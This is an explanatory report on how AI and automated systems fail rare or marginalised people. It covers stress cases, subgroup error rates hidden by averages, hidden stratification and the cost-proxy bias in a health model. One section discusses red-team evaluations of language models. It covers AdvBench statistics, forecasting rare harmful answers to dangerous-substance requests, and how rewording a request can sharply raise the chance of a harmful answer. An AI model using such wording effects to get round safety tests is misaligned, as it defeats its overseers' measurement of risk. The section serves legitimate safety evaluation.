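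A stopped school bus is another everyday sight, and human drivers sometimes pass it illegally too. School Transportation News's *Illegal School Bus Passing Numbers Indicate Decrease, 'Still Too Many'* reports that on one day in the 2025–26 school year, 101,334 US school bus drivers, about a quarter of the total, counted 56,024 vehicles passing their buses illegally. In November 2026, the US road safety regulator opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

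Neither kind of rarity measures severity, meaning how badly someone is hurt when the system gets the case wrong. The table roughly classifies four examples.

| Example | In the data or tests | In the world | If the system gets it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wheelchair user crossing a road | Often scarce, or labelled only as a pedestrian | A small share of pedestrians, but present every day in any city | Death or serious injury |
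| A person in crisis using a chatbot or website | Scarce if the team tests with cheerful or routine messages | Rare in any one session, common over a lifetime | From an insult to a death |
| A stopped school bus | Easy to leave out of a list of special vehicles | Common on school days | Death or injury of a child |
| A name that does not fit a form | Absent if the test names all resemble the developers' own | Common in some communities | From a minor annoyance to a refused benefit |

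The ranges in the last column are wide because severity depends on what the system is for. A newsletter form that rejects someone's surname wastes a minute, while a benefit form that does the same may cost the person a month's rent.

### The wheelchair that went backwards

In her talk *We Count*, Jutta Treviranus, who directs the Inclusive Design Research Centre at OCAD University in Canada, describes her 2015 test of models that guided automated vehicles through intersections. She gave the models a scenario based on a friend who propels her wheelchair backwards, effectively but erratically. Every model chose to drive on and would have run the friend over. The developers told Treviranus to come back after the models had been trained on more data about wheelchair users in intersections. When she tested them again, the models made the same choice with greater confidence.

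A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a model has seen $n$ wheelchairs, all of which moved in the direction they faced. A standard estimate of the probability that the next one will do so too is

$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}.$$

With 10 examples this is about 92%, and with 10,000 it is 99.99%. The larger dataset describes most wheelchair users better, but it also makes the model more certain about a person the data still doesn't describe. Real driving models are far more complicated, but adding typical examples can have the same effect on them. Developers would have needed examples of people moving backwards, or a model that relied more on where the chair was actually going.

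This is Treviranus's own report of what she saw, not a published experiment. She does not name the developers or give the number of models, the amount of added data or the confidence scores. Treviranus (2017), in *Start your machine learning engines and race to the edge!*, describes a friend called Adam who moves the same way because of cerebral palsy, but the article does not mention the test. The friend is "he" in the article and "her" in the talk, perhaps to protect someone's privacy. The story shows a believable way for a model to fail, but not how often models fail this way or how a current car would behave.

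Treviranus pictures people's needs as points on a chart that form a starburst, with about 80% of them packed into the middle fifth of the space and the other 20% scattered across the rest. Data about one person near the middle help a system predict what others nearby need, because their needs are similar. People near the edge differ from one another as well as from those in the middle, so collecting more data on "disabled people" as a single group may do little for any one of them. The 80/20 split comes from a rule of thumb, and she does not claim to have measured it.

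Some evidence supports the idea that these needs are scattered. *Passable for Whom?* (Maia, Martinez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 135 people who use mobility aids. They all looked at the same 50 photographs of sidewalks and said whether they could get past. At least 80% of the people with the same aid agreed in only about 14% of the combinations of photograph and aid. Faced with surface damage, narrow sidewalks or objects in the way, between 30% and 60% of people responded in the opposite direction from their group as a whole. Collecting eight answers from each new person improved predictions of their other answers for 68% of people. These are judgments about photographs, and some people might manage better or worse on the actual sidewalk.

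Datasets rarely record differences as fine as these. Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification in Accessible Automated Vehicle Applications*, found that existing mobility-aid datasets label only the presence of a wheelchair, not its type. Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026), in *PMMA*, note that the main driving datasets mostly do not separate people with mobility aids from other pedestrians, although *nuScenes* (2019) has labels for mobility devices. They filmed a new dataset in a Montréal parking lot, where all the people with wheelchairs, walkers and canes were played by graduate students who did not use mobility aids in daily life. A model could do well on these images even if its training data included no one who moves like Treviranus's friend.

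### Stress cases and decentered cases

Some designers think the term "edge case" is itself harmful because it makes a person's situation sound unimportant. Eric Meyer and Sara Wachter-Boettcher, who wrote a book on the subject for web designers, prefer "stress case", which describes a person's situation rather than its rarity. In McPheeters's interview *Design for Real Life*, Wachter-Boettcher gives the example of Twitter, which told people to be "more clever" when their posts were too long. The joke is harmless when the post is about lunch but hurtful to someone trying to announce a friend's death.

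Wachter-Boettcher argues that each such situation may be rare, but everyone faces some of them. This is the heavy-tail argument applied to people's lives. A design team that accepts it would ask what happens when an ordinary user has a terrible day, instead of how many unusual users it has.

Afsaneh Rigot, a researcher on technology and human rights, thinks the idea of stress cases does not go far enough. In the Belfer Center's *Don't Call Us Edge Cases* (2022), she writes that stress cases still centre on the feelings of mainstream users, whom companies have a commercial reason to please. Her own work concerns people such as gay men in the Middle East and North Africa whom police identify and entrap through dating apps. She calls these "decentered cases" and proposes a method called Design From the Margins, in which design begins with the people most at risk and least protected by law.

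Her best example is the dating app Grindr, which let users disguise its icon as a calculator or calendar so that the app might go unnoticed in a quick police search. The feature was at first fully available only in high-risk countries, but it proved so popular that Grindr made it free everywhere. The company could not have learned how many people wanted a disguised icon by studying users who had never had one.

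Rigot's report for the Belfer Center, *Design From the Margins* (2022), goes further and claims that what designers create for decentered cases "will always be generalizable". A few successes can't support "always", and the sidewalk answers give some reason to doubt it, since people with the same aid often disagreed about the same obstacle. Rigot's case for starting with people at risk does not need this claim, because a feature that keeps someone out of prison is worth building even if nobody else wants it.

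### Which cases should come first?

These critics largely accept that no team can design for everything. Koopman writes that the number of edge cases is, for practical purposes, infinite, and that the question is whether developers can catch enough of them to make the remaining risk acceptable. When McPheeters asked whether there was a cutoff point, Wachter-Boettcher suggested asking how well a design had been tested against real life instead of counting cases. That is good advice, but a team with a month left still has to choose which cases to handle.

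Suppose the invented city can fix only one of two faults. One makes 1 in 50 claimants spend five minutes retyping a form. The other wrongly stops the benefit of 1 claimant in 20,000, who then loses her home. Ranking by frequency would put the form problem first. It would also overlook cases the city never recorded, because their frequency would appear to be zero.

Ranking cases by severity gets this choice right, but severity isn't enough on its own either. Koopman has seen stop signs at naval air stations that hold traffic while jet fighters cross. Ignoring one could be fatal, yet few developers should train for these signs before school buses. A team needs to know how often a case occurs in the world as well as how bad it is. It also needs to ask the right people how bad it is, since a caseworker may consider a nine-day delay minor while the claimant knows her rent is due on the third.

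Expected harm, which is frequency multiplied by severity, is a better guide than either alone. However, a system can lower total harm while shifting the remaining harm onto people who were already disadvantaged. Koopman and Widen argue that a self-driving car must be safer on average and also limit such transfers of risk to vulnerable groups.

Which faults can wait depends partly on whether their effects can be reversed. The city can correct a misspelled name next week if somebody notices it and has the power to change it. It can also pay a late benefit in full, but that won't undo an eviction caused by the delay.

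It also matters whether people can avoid the system. Someone who dislikes Twitter's jokes can close the app, but a pedestrian can't opt out of meeting a driverless car, and a claimant can't take her claim to a rival benefits office. Companies have less commercial reason to fix problems for people who aren't their customers, so a priority rule has to give those people more weight than the market does. Other people can avoid a system only by giving up something important. A gay man could delete a dating app to be safe from the police, but he might lose his only way to meet other gay men.

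Frequency is the weakest of the four criteria to start with. A more defensible rule would start with severe and irreversible harms to people who can't avoid the system, then use frequency in the world to choose between harms of similar severity. Wheelchair users and school buses would rank near the top for a driverless car, and an unusual surname would rank much higher for a benefit form than for a newsletter. This is a judgment about fairness as much as risk, and a company might reasonably weigh the criteria differently.

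No ranking can include a case that nobody has thought of, so a system also needs a way to handle surprises. Koopman points to the remote staff who help driverless cars in confusing situations. The staff need enough time and information to understand the scene, and the car has to detect that it needs help. Machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in these situations. If Treviranus's account is right, the extra wheelchair data would have made the models less likely to signal that they needed help with her friend.

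## How does an average score hide the people a system fails?

A team can include the right people in its tests and still overlook how badly its system treats them, because teams usually judge a system by its aggregate score. Suppose 100,000 honest people claim housing benefit from the invented city, and 2% of them have irregular incomes, for example from seasonal work. The city's tool wrongly flags 40% of the people with irregular incomes and 3% of everyone else.

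If $s_g$ is the share of claimants who belong to group $g$, and $a_g$ is the tool's accuracy for that group, the aggregate accuracy is

$$A = \sum_g s_g a_g = 0.98 \times 0.97 + 0.02 \times 0.60 = 0.9626.$$

The tool is 96.26% accurate overall, but it is 97% accurate for the majority and 60% accurate for the minority. A manager who saw only the overall figure would have no reason to suspect this gap. Averaging also affects which problems look worth fixing.

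| Possible improvement | Fewer people wrongly flagged | Gain in aggregate accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the error rate for irregular incomes from 40% to 3% | 740 | 0.74 points |
| Cut the error rate for everyone else from 3% to 2% | 980 | 0.98 points |

A team that maximises the average would choose the second improvement. Even if the team removed every wrong flag among people with irregular incomes, the average would rise by only 0.80 points.

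The average has some value, because the second improvement does spare more people. But that improvement is the wrong priority, because the errors fall so heavily on a few people. If the city screened every claim afresh each month, a claimant with an irregular income would have a payment wrongly held nearly five times a year, compared with about once every three years for other claimants. The second improvement would reduce the other claimants' rate to once every four years and do nothing for those with irregular incomes.

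Some averages can hide even more, because errors in opposite directions cancel. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) points out that when language models stand in for survey respondents, their answers can match the population's average while being wrong for every subgroup. Similarly, a tool that overestimated half the claimants' incomes by £100 and underestimated the other half by £100 would have an average error of zero.

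### What a thousand test cases can show

Reporting results for each subgroup can reveal these failures, but a test may include too few people from a subgroup to measure its error rate precisely. A random sample of 1,000 claimants would contain about 20 with irregular incomes. If the tool wrongly flagged 8 of them, the 95% confidence interval (the range of true rates reasonably compatible with that result) would be roughly 22% to 61%. For the other 980 claimants, the interval would be about 2% to 4%.

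Twenty people are enough to expose a gap this large, since even 22% is far above 3%, but not enough to reliably expose a smaller one. If the group's true rate were 10%, the city would expect two wrong flags among the 20, but a group of 20 with the majority's 3% rate would also have two or more about one time in eight.

A larger random sample can make an auditor more certain of a misleading overall result. In *Conformance as a Distribution*, deVadoss (2026) calculated how often a hypothetical system would pass an audit that required clear evidence of a failure rate below 5%. The system failed 15% of the time on 2% of cases and 2% of the time on the other 98%. An audit of 400 random cases would pass it 80% of the time, and an audit of 1,600 would pass it almost every time, because its overall failure rate is below 5%.

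Checking the small group separately would take 312 of its members, and finding that many would take about 15,600 randomly chosen cases. If the group were half as large, the random sample would have to be twice as large. The city could avoid most of this work by sampling directly from people with irregular incomes, but only if its records showed who they were.

Medical datasets often have the same shortage. *KAISEN* (2026) describes an audit of clinical risk models that compared 78 subgroups of patients. The median subgroup had 308 patients, and the smallest, uninsured Black patients, had 30. In the paper's simulations, comparisons with 500 patients per group detected a true five-point gap only 9% of the time. A simpler formula in the same paper gives more favorable estimates, but 30 patients would still be far too few by that formula.

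For very small groups, no result could be statistically significant. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates this limit for groups of different sizes. Suppose a system refuses half of all applicants, including all four members of some group. Chance alone would produce four refusals one time in 16, which is too often to meet the usual standard of one in 20.

A system may therefore treat a small group badly even when a test finds "no significant difference." In experiments reported in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), a test detected the same 15-point gap in about 95% of runs with a subgroup of 120 but only about 9% with a subgroup of 5. The paper recommends treating such cases as unresolved and looking for other evidence, such as which features the system uses. The city could check whether its model treats a sudden change in income as a sign of fraud, which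 could explain the wrong flags even if the test included very few of the people concerned.

### No failures in $n$ tests

Now suppose that the tool wrongly flagged none of the 20 claimants with irregular incomes. If the true error rate is $p$ and the cases are independent, the probability of no errors in $n$ tests is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

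$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 20 claimants, the rule gives 15%, close to the exact figure of 14%. The tool could make no errors on the group in this test and still wrongly flag its members more than four times as often as other people.

Drug safety specialists use the rule when a side effect has not appeared in any trial. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators require this, and the rule also works for subgroups defined by age or sex.

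In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applied the same reasoning to tests in which evaluators try to make a model produce harmful answers. AdvBench, a popular test of this kind, has 520 prompts. A model that gave no harmful answers to them could still give a harmful answer to one in every 174 similar prompts.

Kaur argues that clean results are nonetheless good evidence about common harms. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model gives harmful answers 1% or 0.5% of the time. If 520 prompts produce no harmful answers, the odds of the higher rate are divided by about 14. If the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result divides the odds by only 1.3. If the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000 and the lower rate is still half of it, even 100,000 clean results would not halve the odds.

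All these calculations assume that the test cases are independent and resemble those the system will handle in use. The city would learn much less from 20 seasonal workers from the same farm than from 20 people with different jobs, because the tool might treat all the farm workers alike.

### Thousands of subgroups

Claimants differ in more than income. If the city records six attributes with four possible values each, there are $4^6 = 4{,}096$ possible subgroups. A test with 1,000 cases would leave at least 3,096 subgroups empty. Even the full 100,000 claimants would average only about 24 per subgroup.

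More data would not completely solve the problem. If the city compared every subgroup with the average at the usual 5% threshold, about 200 would look unusual by chance alone. To avoid this, the city would have to set a stricter threshold, which requires more cases. For example, if the city found no errors in any subgroup and wanted 95% confidence in all 4,096 upper limits at once, the 3 in the rule of three would become about 11.

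Reporting error rates for one attribute at a time is easier, but it can miss a problem. Suppose the tool wrongly flags 20% of self-employed parents and 20% of employees without children, but nobody else. If the four combinations of job and family are equally common, the error rate is 10% for each of the groups in the report: parents, people without children, employees and the self-employed. The report would show no difference between these groups, even though all the errors fall on half the claimants.

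*Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* recommends combining the two or three attributes most relevant to the decision when the sample is large enough. This keeps the number of subgroups manageable, but someone has to guess which attributes matter. Software can also search for failing combinations.

Checking only the usual demographic categories may miss the people a system fails. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) examined predictions of how Alzheimer's disease would progress. The prediction method gives a range for each patient, with a guarantee that a certain share of outcomes, such as 90%, will fall inside. The guarantee held across all patients but failed for high-risk subgroups in 57 of the 68 combinations tested. The shortfall averaged 6.1 points for groups defined by clinical risk and zero for groups defined by sex,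 age, education or race.

Calculating separate ranges for each subgroup didn't reliably help. Ranges that should have contained 95% of outcomes contained only 58% for people with two copies of a variant of the APOE gene.

### Groups without a label

All these comparisons require a record of who belongs to which group. The city's form might record last month's income but not whether a person's income varies from month to month. The test results would then include the tool's errors, but nobody could sort them by whether income varies, the attribute that explains them.

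Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) called this problem hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. One model they studied detected pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in chest X-rays with an AUC of 0.87, meaning that it would score a random X-ray with the condition higher than a random one without it 87% of the time.

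A radiologist reviewing the model's mistakes noticed that many of the patients it missed had no chest drain, the tube doctors often insert to treat a collapsed lung. After labelling the drains, the researchers found an AUC of 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. About 80% of the collapsed-lung cases in the test had a drain. The overall score therefore mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated, while the model did worse on untreated patients, for whom the condition can be fatal.

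An average score can also hide failures on rare or subtle forms of a condition, even without a misleading clue like the drain. Another model detected 98.1% of hip fractures overall but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. Just 38 of the 643 fractures in the test were subtle, so they had little effect on the overall rate.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also considered how to find such groups. Experts can list and label them in advance, but they may leave out an important one. Someone who looks through the errors may notice a group that nobody thought to list, as the radiologist did, but can easily miss a rare one.

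Software can help find the groups a model fails on by clustering images that the model represents in similar ways. On the chest X-rays, 17% of cases had drains in a cluster with many errors, compared with 84% in a cluster with fewer errors. This method didn't usefully separate the images in a dataset of bone and joint X-rays.

*Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that developers' information about patients does not always match the groups a system fails. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) also identifies a weakness in clustering. Training encourages a model to ignore differences between images that are irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as how a scanner produced them. If those differences still cause errors, they may be hard to find in the model's representation of the images.

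### Errors of unequal severity

An accuracy score also treats all errors as equally bad, whether a wrong flag leads to a phone call or to someone losing their home. Chang, Pham and colleagues studied this kind of averaging in air traffic control in *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (2026). The team, led from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, gave eight language models 500 instructions from controllers to pilots. The models had to extract details such as the aircraft's callsign, altitude and runway.

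Standard scores give each detail the same weight. Chang and colleagues used severity ratings from 40 air traffic controllers in China, Singapore and India to set weights between 0.2 and 1. With these weights, a wrong runway counts five times as much as the wrong name for the controller the pilot should contact.

Even with these weights, a model can make up for a dangerous mistake by getting enough minor details right. The team therefore preferred a geometric mean, which multiplies the results together instead of adding them. If $u$ is the share of the total weight that a model gets wrong in an instruction, the two scores are

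$$\text{weighted average} = 1-u, \qquad \text{geometric score} \approx 0.00001^{\,u}.$$

In one example, a pilot was instructed to descend to flight level 240, or about 24,000 feet, but the extracted altitude was flight level 250. This error received a weighted average of 0.68 but a geometric score of 0.02. Confusing the ground controller with the tower received a weighted average of 0.92 and a geometric score of 0.39.

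GPT-5.4, the best of the eight models tested without extra instructions or training, scored 0.737 on the standard measure and 0.541 on the geometric one. The drop is weak evidence that the standard score is too generous, because a geometric mean can't be higher than the corresponding weighted average. Its size also depends on the constant 0.00001, which the team introduced to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. With 0.01 instead, the altitude error would score about 0.23. The team reports that the main model rankings stayed stable when it varied such choices.

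Controllers' judgments are better evidence for the geometric score. Controllers rated how acceptable 200 outputs were, and their ratings correlated at 0.68 with the geometric score, 0.59 with the weighted average and 0.44 with the standard measure. The choice of score can also affect which model a buyer would pick. DeepSeek-V4-Flash ranked below GPT-5.1 on the standard measure but above it on the geometric score.

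A severity-weighted score can still miss dangers outside the task it covers. GPT-4o mini and Qwen-Plus had nearly identical geometric scores, 0.338 and 0.343. In a second test, the models judged how serious it was when a pilot repeated an instruction incorrectly. GPT-4o mini underestimated the danger in 45.9% of 1,000 examples, and Qwen-Plus in 4.9%. The researchers constructed these examples to cover each type of error equally, so the percentages do not show how often the models would underestimate the danger in real radio traffic.

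The severity of the harm could also change the city's choice between its two improvements. One would spare 980 people a wrongly held payment, and the other would spare 740 people with irregular incomes. The second would prevent more harm overall if a held payment did at least a third more damage to them. This seems plausible, because they may be less able to cover the rent from their next pay.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

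The rule of three uses only the number of failures in a test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from the same number of queries by measuring how close the model comes to failing on each one. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a query that gets a safe answer today might get a harmful one on the thousandth try. For each query, the researchers estimate the probability $p$ of the harmful answer and convert it to a score:

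$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p).$$

Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of queries that score above $\psi$. Among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of this share often falls roughly along a straight line:

$$\ln S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b.$$

The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. To forecast the score that one query in $n$ will exceed, they set $S(\psi)$ to $1/n$, which gives $\psi_n = -(\ln n + b)/a$. Since $a$ is negative, each tenfold increase in the number of queries raises the forecast score by the same amount. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for a test of 1,000 queries.

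| How rare the query is | Score | Probability of a harmful answer | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.0 | 0.06% | The test |
| 1 in 1,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% | The test |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% | The forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | −0.5 | 19% | The forecast |

Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all test sizes, the figure was 72%, and the forecasts were too low 34% of the time. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but without a forecast, testers who saw no failures in 900 queries would know very little about the worst of 90,000.

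Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful output, because estimating the probability of any harmful answer takes many more samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found a way to use 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They make an unsafe version of the model, which gives harmful answers more often, and then correct for the difference mathematically. The method requires access to the model's internal workings.

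Angell and colleagues also found that ordinary rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A developer who tests only one wording could therefore badly misjudge the risk, even with a precise estimate for that wording.

The forecasts assume that the line stays straight beyond the test data and that the test includes the kinds of queries that will be riskiest in use. Ten scores are also a small sample, so an unusual test set can shift the line considerably. Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts on at most about a thousand times as many queries as they had tested, whereas popular chatbots handle billions.

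In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the method on real user messages marked as toxic. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. Their forecasts were too low for all eleven models.

They show that forecasts can be far too low when the test is missing a rare, risky kind of input. For example, if the tool handles 1 in 10,000 of the city's claimants very badly because of their circumstances, a random test of 1,000 claims has about a 90% chance of including none of them. The line would then describe the risk to everyone else, and extending it would not reveal the risk to the missing group.

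Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its riskiest scores follow the line more closely. On the toxic messages, this cut the squared forecast error to about a third while barely changing the model. They tried it on models with up to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. The training also needs many more examples than the test does, including rare kinds of input, so a team would already have to know where to find those inputs.

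## Why do development teams not see these failures coming?

Teams can miss failures because their tests include too few of the right cases, but also because they measure the wrong thing, never think to look, or release a system despite a warning. The causes include how a team defines its problem, who tests the system, what the company rewards, and how seriously it takes warnings without numbers to support them.

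### Predicting cost instead of need

Many US health systems run care programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra appointments and dedicated nurses. Places are expensive, so they use commercial models to choose patients. By industry estimates, models of this type score about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one of the most widely used models, using records from 2013 to 2015 on 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward the 3% of patients with the highest scores and asked doctors to consider everyone else above the 55th percentile.

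The programme was meant for the patients with the greatest health needs, but the developers trained the model to predict how much each patient's care would cost the following year. Cost was a convenient proxy for need because insurance records already contained it and sicker patients usually cost more to treat.

A model is well calibrated across two groups if people with the same score have the same average outcome, whichever group they belong to. If $R$ is the score and $Y$ the outcome, this means

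$$E[Y \mid R, \text{Black}] = E[Y \mid R, \text{White}].$$

Black and White patients with the same score had roughly equal costs, but the Black patients were sicker. At the median score, Black patients' care cost $5,147 a year and White patients' care cost $4,995. At the score where the hospital began to put patients forward automatically, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

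The two results are compatible because Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year than the care of White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference, including difficulty reaching a clinic or getting time off work, lower trust in the health system, and how doctors treat Black patients. A model that predicted cost accurately would therefore underestimate Black patients' needs. The developers had left race out of the model's inputs, but that did not prevent the problem.

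A test of how well the model predicted cost could not have revealed the problem either. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used models, including this one, it also judged their accuracy by cost. Using cost looked reasonable, and it led to a failure of construct validity across the industry.

To see how much the choice mattered, the researchers trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only what each one predicted. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

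| What the model predicted | Their share of all patients' costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Share of them who were Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. It also made the model somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, which might matter to a health system trying to save money.

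The paper's best-known figure, which is larger, comes from a simulation in which the share of Black patients among those put forward automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. It used patients' actual health during the year in question, data no model could have had in advance. The 46.5% therefore shows how large the disparity was, but a better model would probably not reach it.

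Doctors made the final decisions about many patients, but they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among people with similar scores would have made this 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health at each level of the score would have made it 26.9%.

When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated their analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then changed the target to an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost, keeping the same inputs and training method. The excess fell 84%, to 7,758. This test of the new target did not measure whether patients got better care.

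A count of chronic conditions is a proxy too, and may miss illness in people who rarely see a doctor. But laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score, so the main finding does not depend on the count. Later researchers have returned to the case. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines how the choice of risk factors, as well as the target, affects the result. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* compares possible targets using only 1,024 patients, or 3% of the available data. A team could run a check that small, but someone would first have to suggest a target other than cost.

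### What teams leave out of the problem

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, trace such mistakes to abstraction, the habit of describing a system only by its inputs and outputs, which computer scientists learn early. Abstraction makes software easier to build and reuse, but it can also remove facts that determine whether the software treats people fairly. Developers often choose what to predict without much discussion, based on the data they happen to have, and the use of medical cost fits this description.

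"Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" names five "traps". One is the framing trap, which means testing only part of the system that produces the outcome. For example, some US courts use a tool that estimates the risk that a defendant will miss a hearing, and a judge then decides whether to release the defendant. Suppose the tool recommends detaining 20% of the defendants in each of two racial groups. If the judge follows every recommendation for one group but, in the other, releases half of those the tool recommends detaining, the court detains 20% of one group and 10% of the other. A test of the tool alone would miss this difference.

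The portability trap is when developers move a tool to a new setting, such as another court, where its assumptions no longer hold. The formalism trap is treating a mathematical formula as the full meaning of fairness, which also depends on procedure and on values that people dispute. The ripple effect trap is overlooking how a tool changes the behaviour of the people around it. The solutionism trap is starting from the technology and never asking whether the problem needs it.

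Selbst and colleagues offer these categories for thinking about mistakes, but do not measure how often developers make them. A team cannot avoid the mistakes by modelling everything, since a model of the whole court system would be unworkable. The paper's more practical advice is to include at least one social element along with the technical ones. In the invented city, that could be the caseworker. Testers would then check both which claims the tool flagged and which claims caseworkers refused after seeing its score, though they would still learn nothing about the landlords.

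### Who does the testing

A team may also overlook a problem because none of its members has ever had it. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) describes interviews with 12 people who worked on AI products, 10 of whom said they tested inside the product team. Interviewees reported that small groups of developers often had blind spots. One wanted users to help find "unknown unknowns", and another said that outsiders had revealed problems that internal teams had never considered. Practitioners quoted in *Bias Smells in AI Software Development* (2026) said that homogeneous teams were less likely to question the assumptions in their data and requirements.

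This testimony is good evidence that small internal teams miss things outsiders notice, but much weaker evidence that diverse teams find more failures. A manager who brings in five outsiders and then learns of a new problem doesn't know whether five more developers would also have found it.

There is a plausible reason to expect diversity to help. Suppose each tester has a 20% chance of noticing a fault, independently of the others. The chance that ten testers all miss it is

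$$(1-0.2)^{10} \approx 0.11.$$

If all ten people lack the experience needed to recognise the fault, they will miss it every time, and so will ten more people like them. One person who has that experience may help more than the other twenty. But the relevant experience varies from fault to fault. The city could assemble a team that was diverse in race, sex and nationality but whose members were all on monthly salaries. That team might not think to test a claim from a seasonal worker.

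*STAR* (2024) reviews who has done "red teaming", in which testers try to make a model produce harmful answers. In earlier studies, most testers identified as white, heterosexual and without disabilities, and most testing has used English. The paper argues that this can leave risks to other groups undetected. The argument is most convincing for language, because testers can't judge answers they can't read. For other characteristics, the paper shows which groups were underrepresented but doesn't measure how many failures were missed as a result.

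In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), 71 people from one university course searched for failures in AI systems, and the number of successful attacks varied substantially between them. Skill or effort could explain this as easily as background, and the study did not compare diverse teams with homogeneous ones. Such a comparison would give both kinds of team the same system and the same number of hours, then count the distinct failures each team found. Published experiments of this kind are hard to find, so the stronger claim about diversity remains plausible but unproven. A company could still have good reason to include affected people in testing, since they often know better than developers how much a failure would hurt.

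Testers' relationship to the company matters as well as their background. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) points out that internal teams have conflicts of interest and may therefore never recommend blocking a release. Outside testers may be more willing to recommend it but often have no power to enforce it.

### What companies have reason to report

Companies publish far less about the social effects of their models than outside evaluators do. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) analysed 186 reports that developers published when they released models, and 248 later sources, most of them from third parties. The study looked for evaluations of seven topics: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental cost, privacy, financial cost, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. A topic scored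 0 if the report did not evaluate it, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results with little explanation of the method, and 3 for a full account. Developers' reports averaged 0.77, and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64.

The scores measure whether and how fully someone reported an evaluation, not its quality, so a poor test described in detail could score 3 and an excellent unpublished test would score 0. The study also covered models before anyone had put them to a particular use, so even a perfect score would not mean a developer had carried out an impact evaluation.

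Part of the gap comes from how the researchers collected the two sets. They scored every release report on all seven topics and gave a zero for each topic it left out. They found third-party sources by searching for evaluations of each topic, so those sources were unlikely to score zero. On bias, 125 of the 186 release reports contained no evaluation. Judging by the quarterly averages, the other 61 averaged a respectable score of about 2.1. The main problem with developers' reporting on bias was therefore that most release reports left it out.

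Reporting on bias also declined for several years. The table combines the study's quarterly averages into longer periods.

| Release date | Models | Average score for bias reporting |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 0.94 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.87 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.58 |
| January to June 2025 | 36 | 0.42 |
| July to September 2025 | 11 | 1.09 |

Some established developers also reported less, so new companies with thin reports may not be the only reason the average fell. Meta described its bias evaluations well for its early OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2 models, but only vaguely for the latest release in the study. Reuel and colleagues saw similar trends at Google and Anthropic. The rise in the last quarter is based on 11 models, so a few detailed reports could account for it. The researchers finished collecting reports in October 2025, too early to tell whether the improvement lasted.

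The researchers also interviewed ten people about the reasons. One, a model designer at a company, said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The designer added that bias was not a priority and that the company played it down in the current political climate. A university researcher said that companies worry about toxic output because it can damage their reputation, while bias and unequal performance seem less of a threat. The reports are consistent with this, since half of them evaluated sensitive content but only a third evaluated bias. An interviewee at a non-profit organisation blamed a shortage of researchers.

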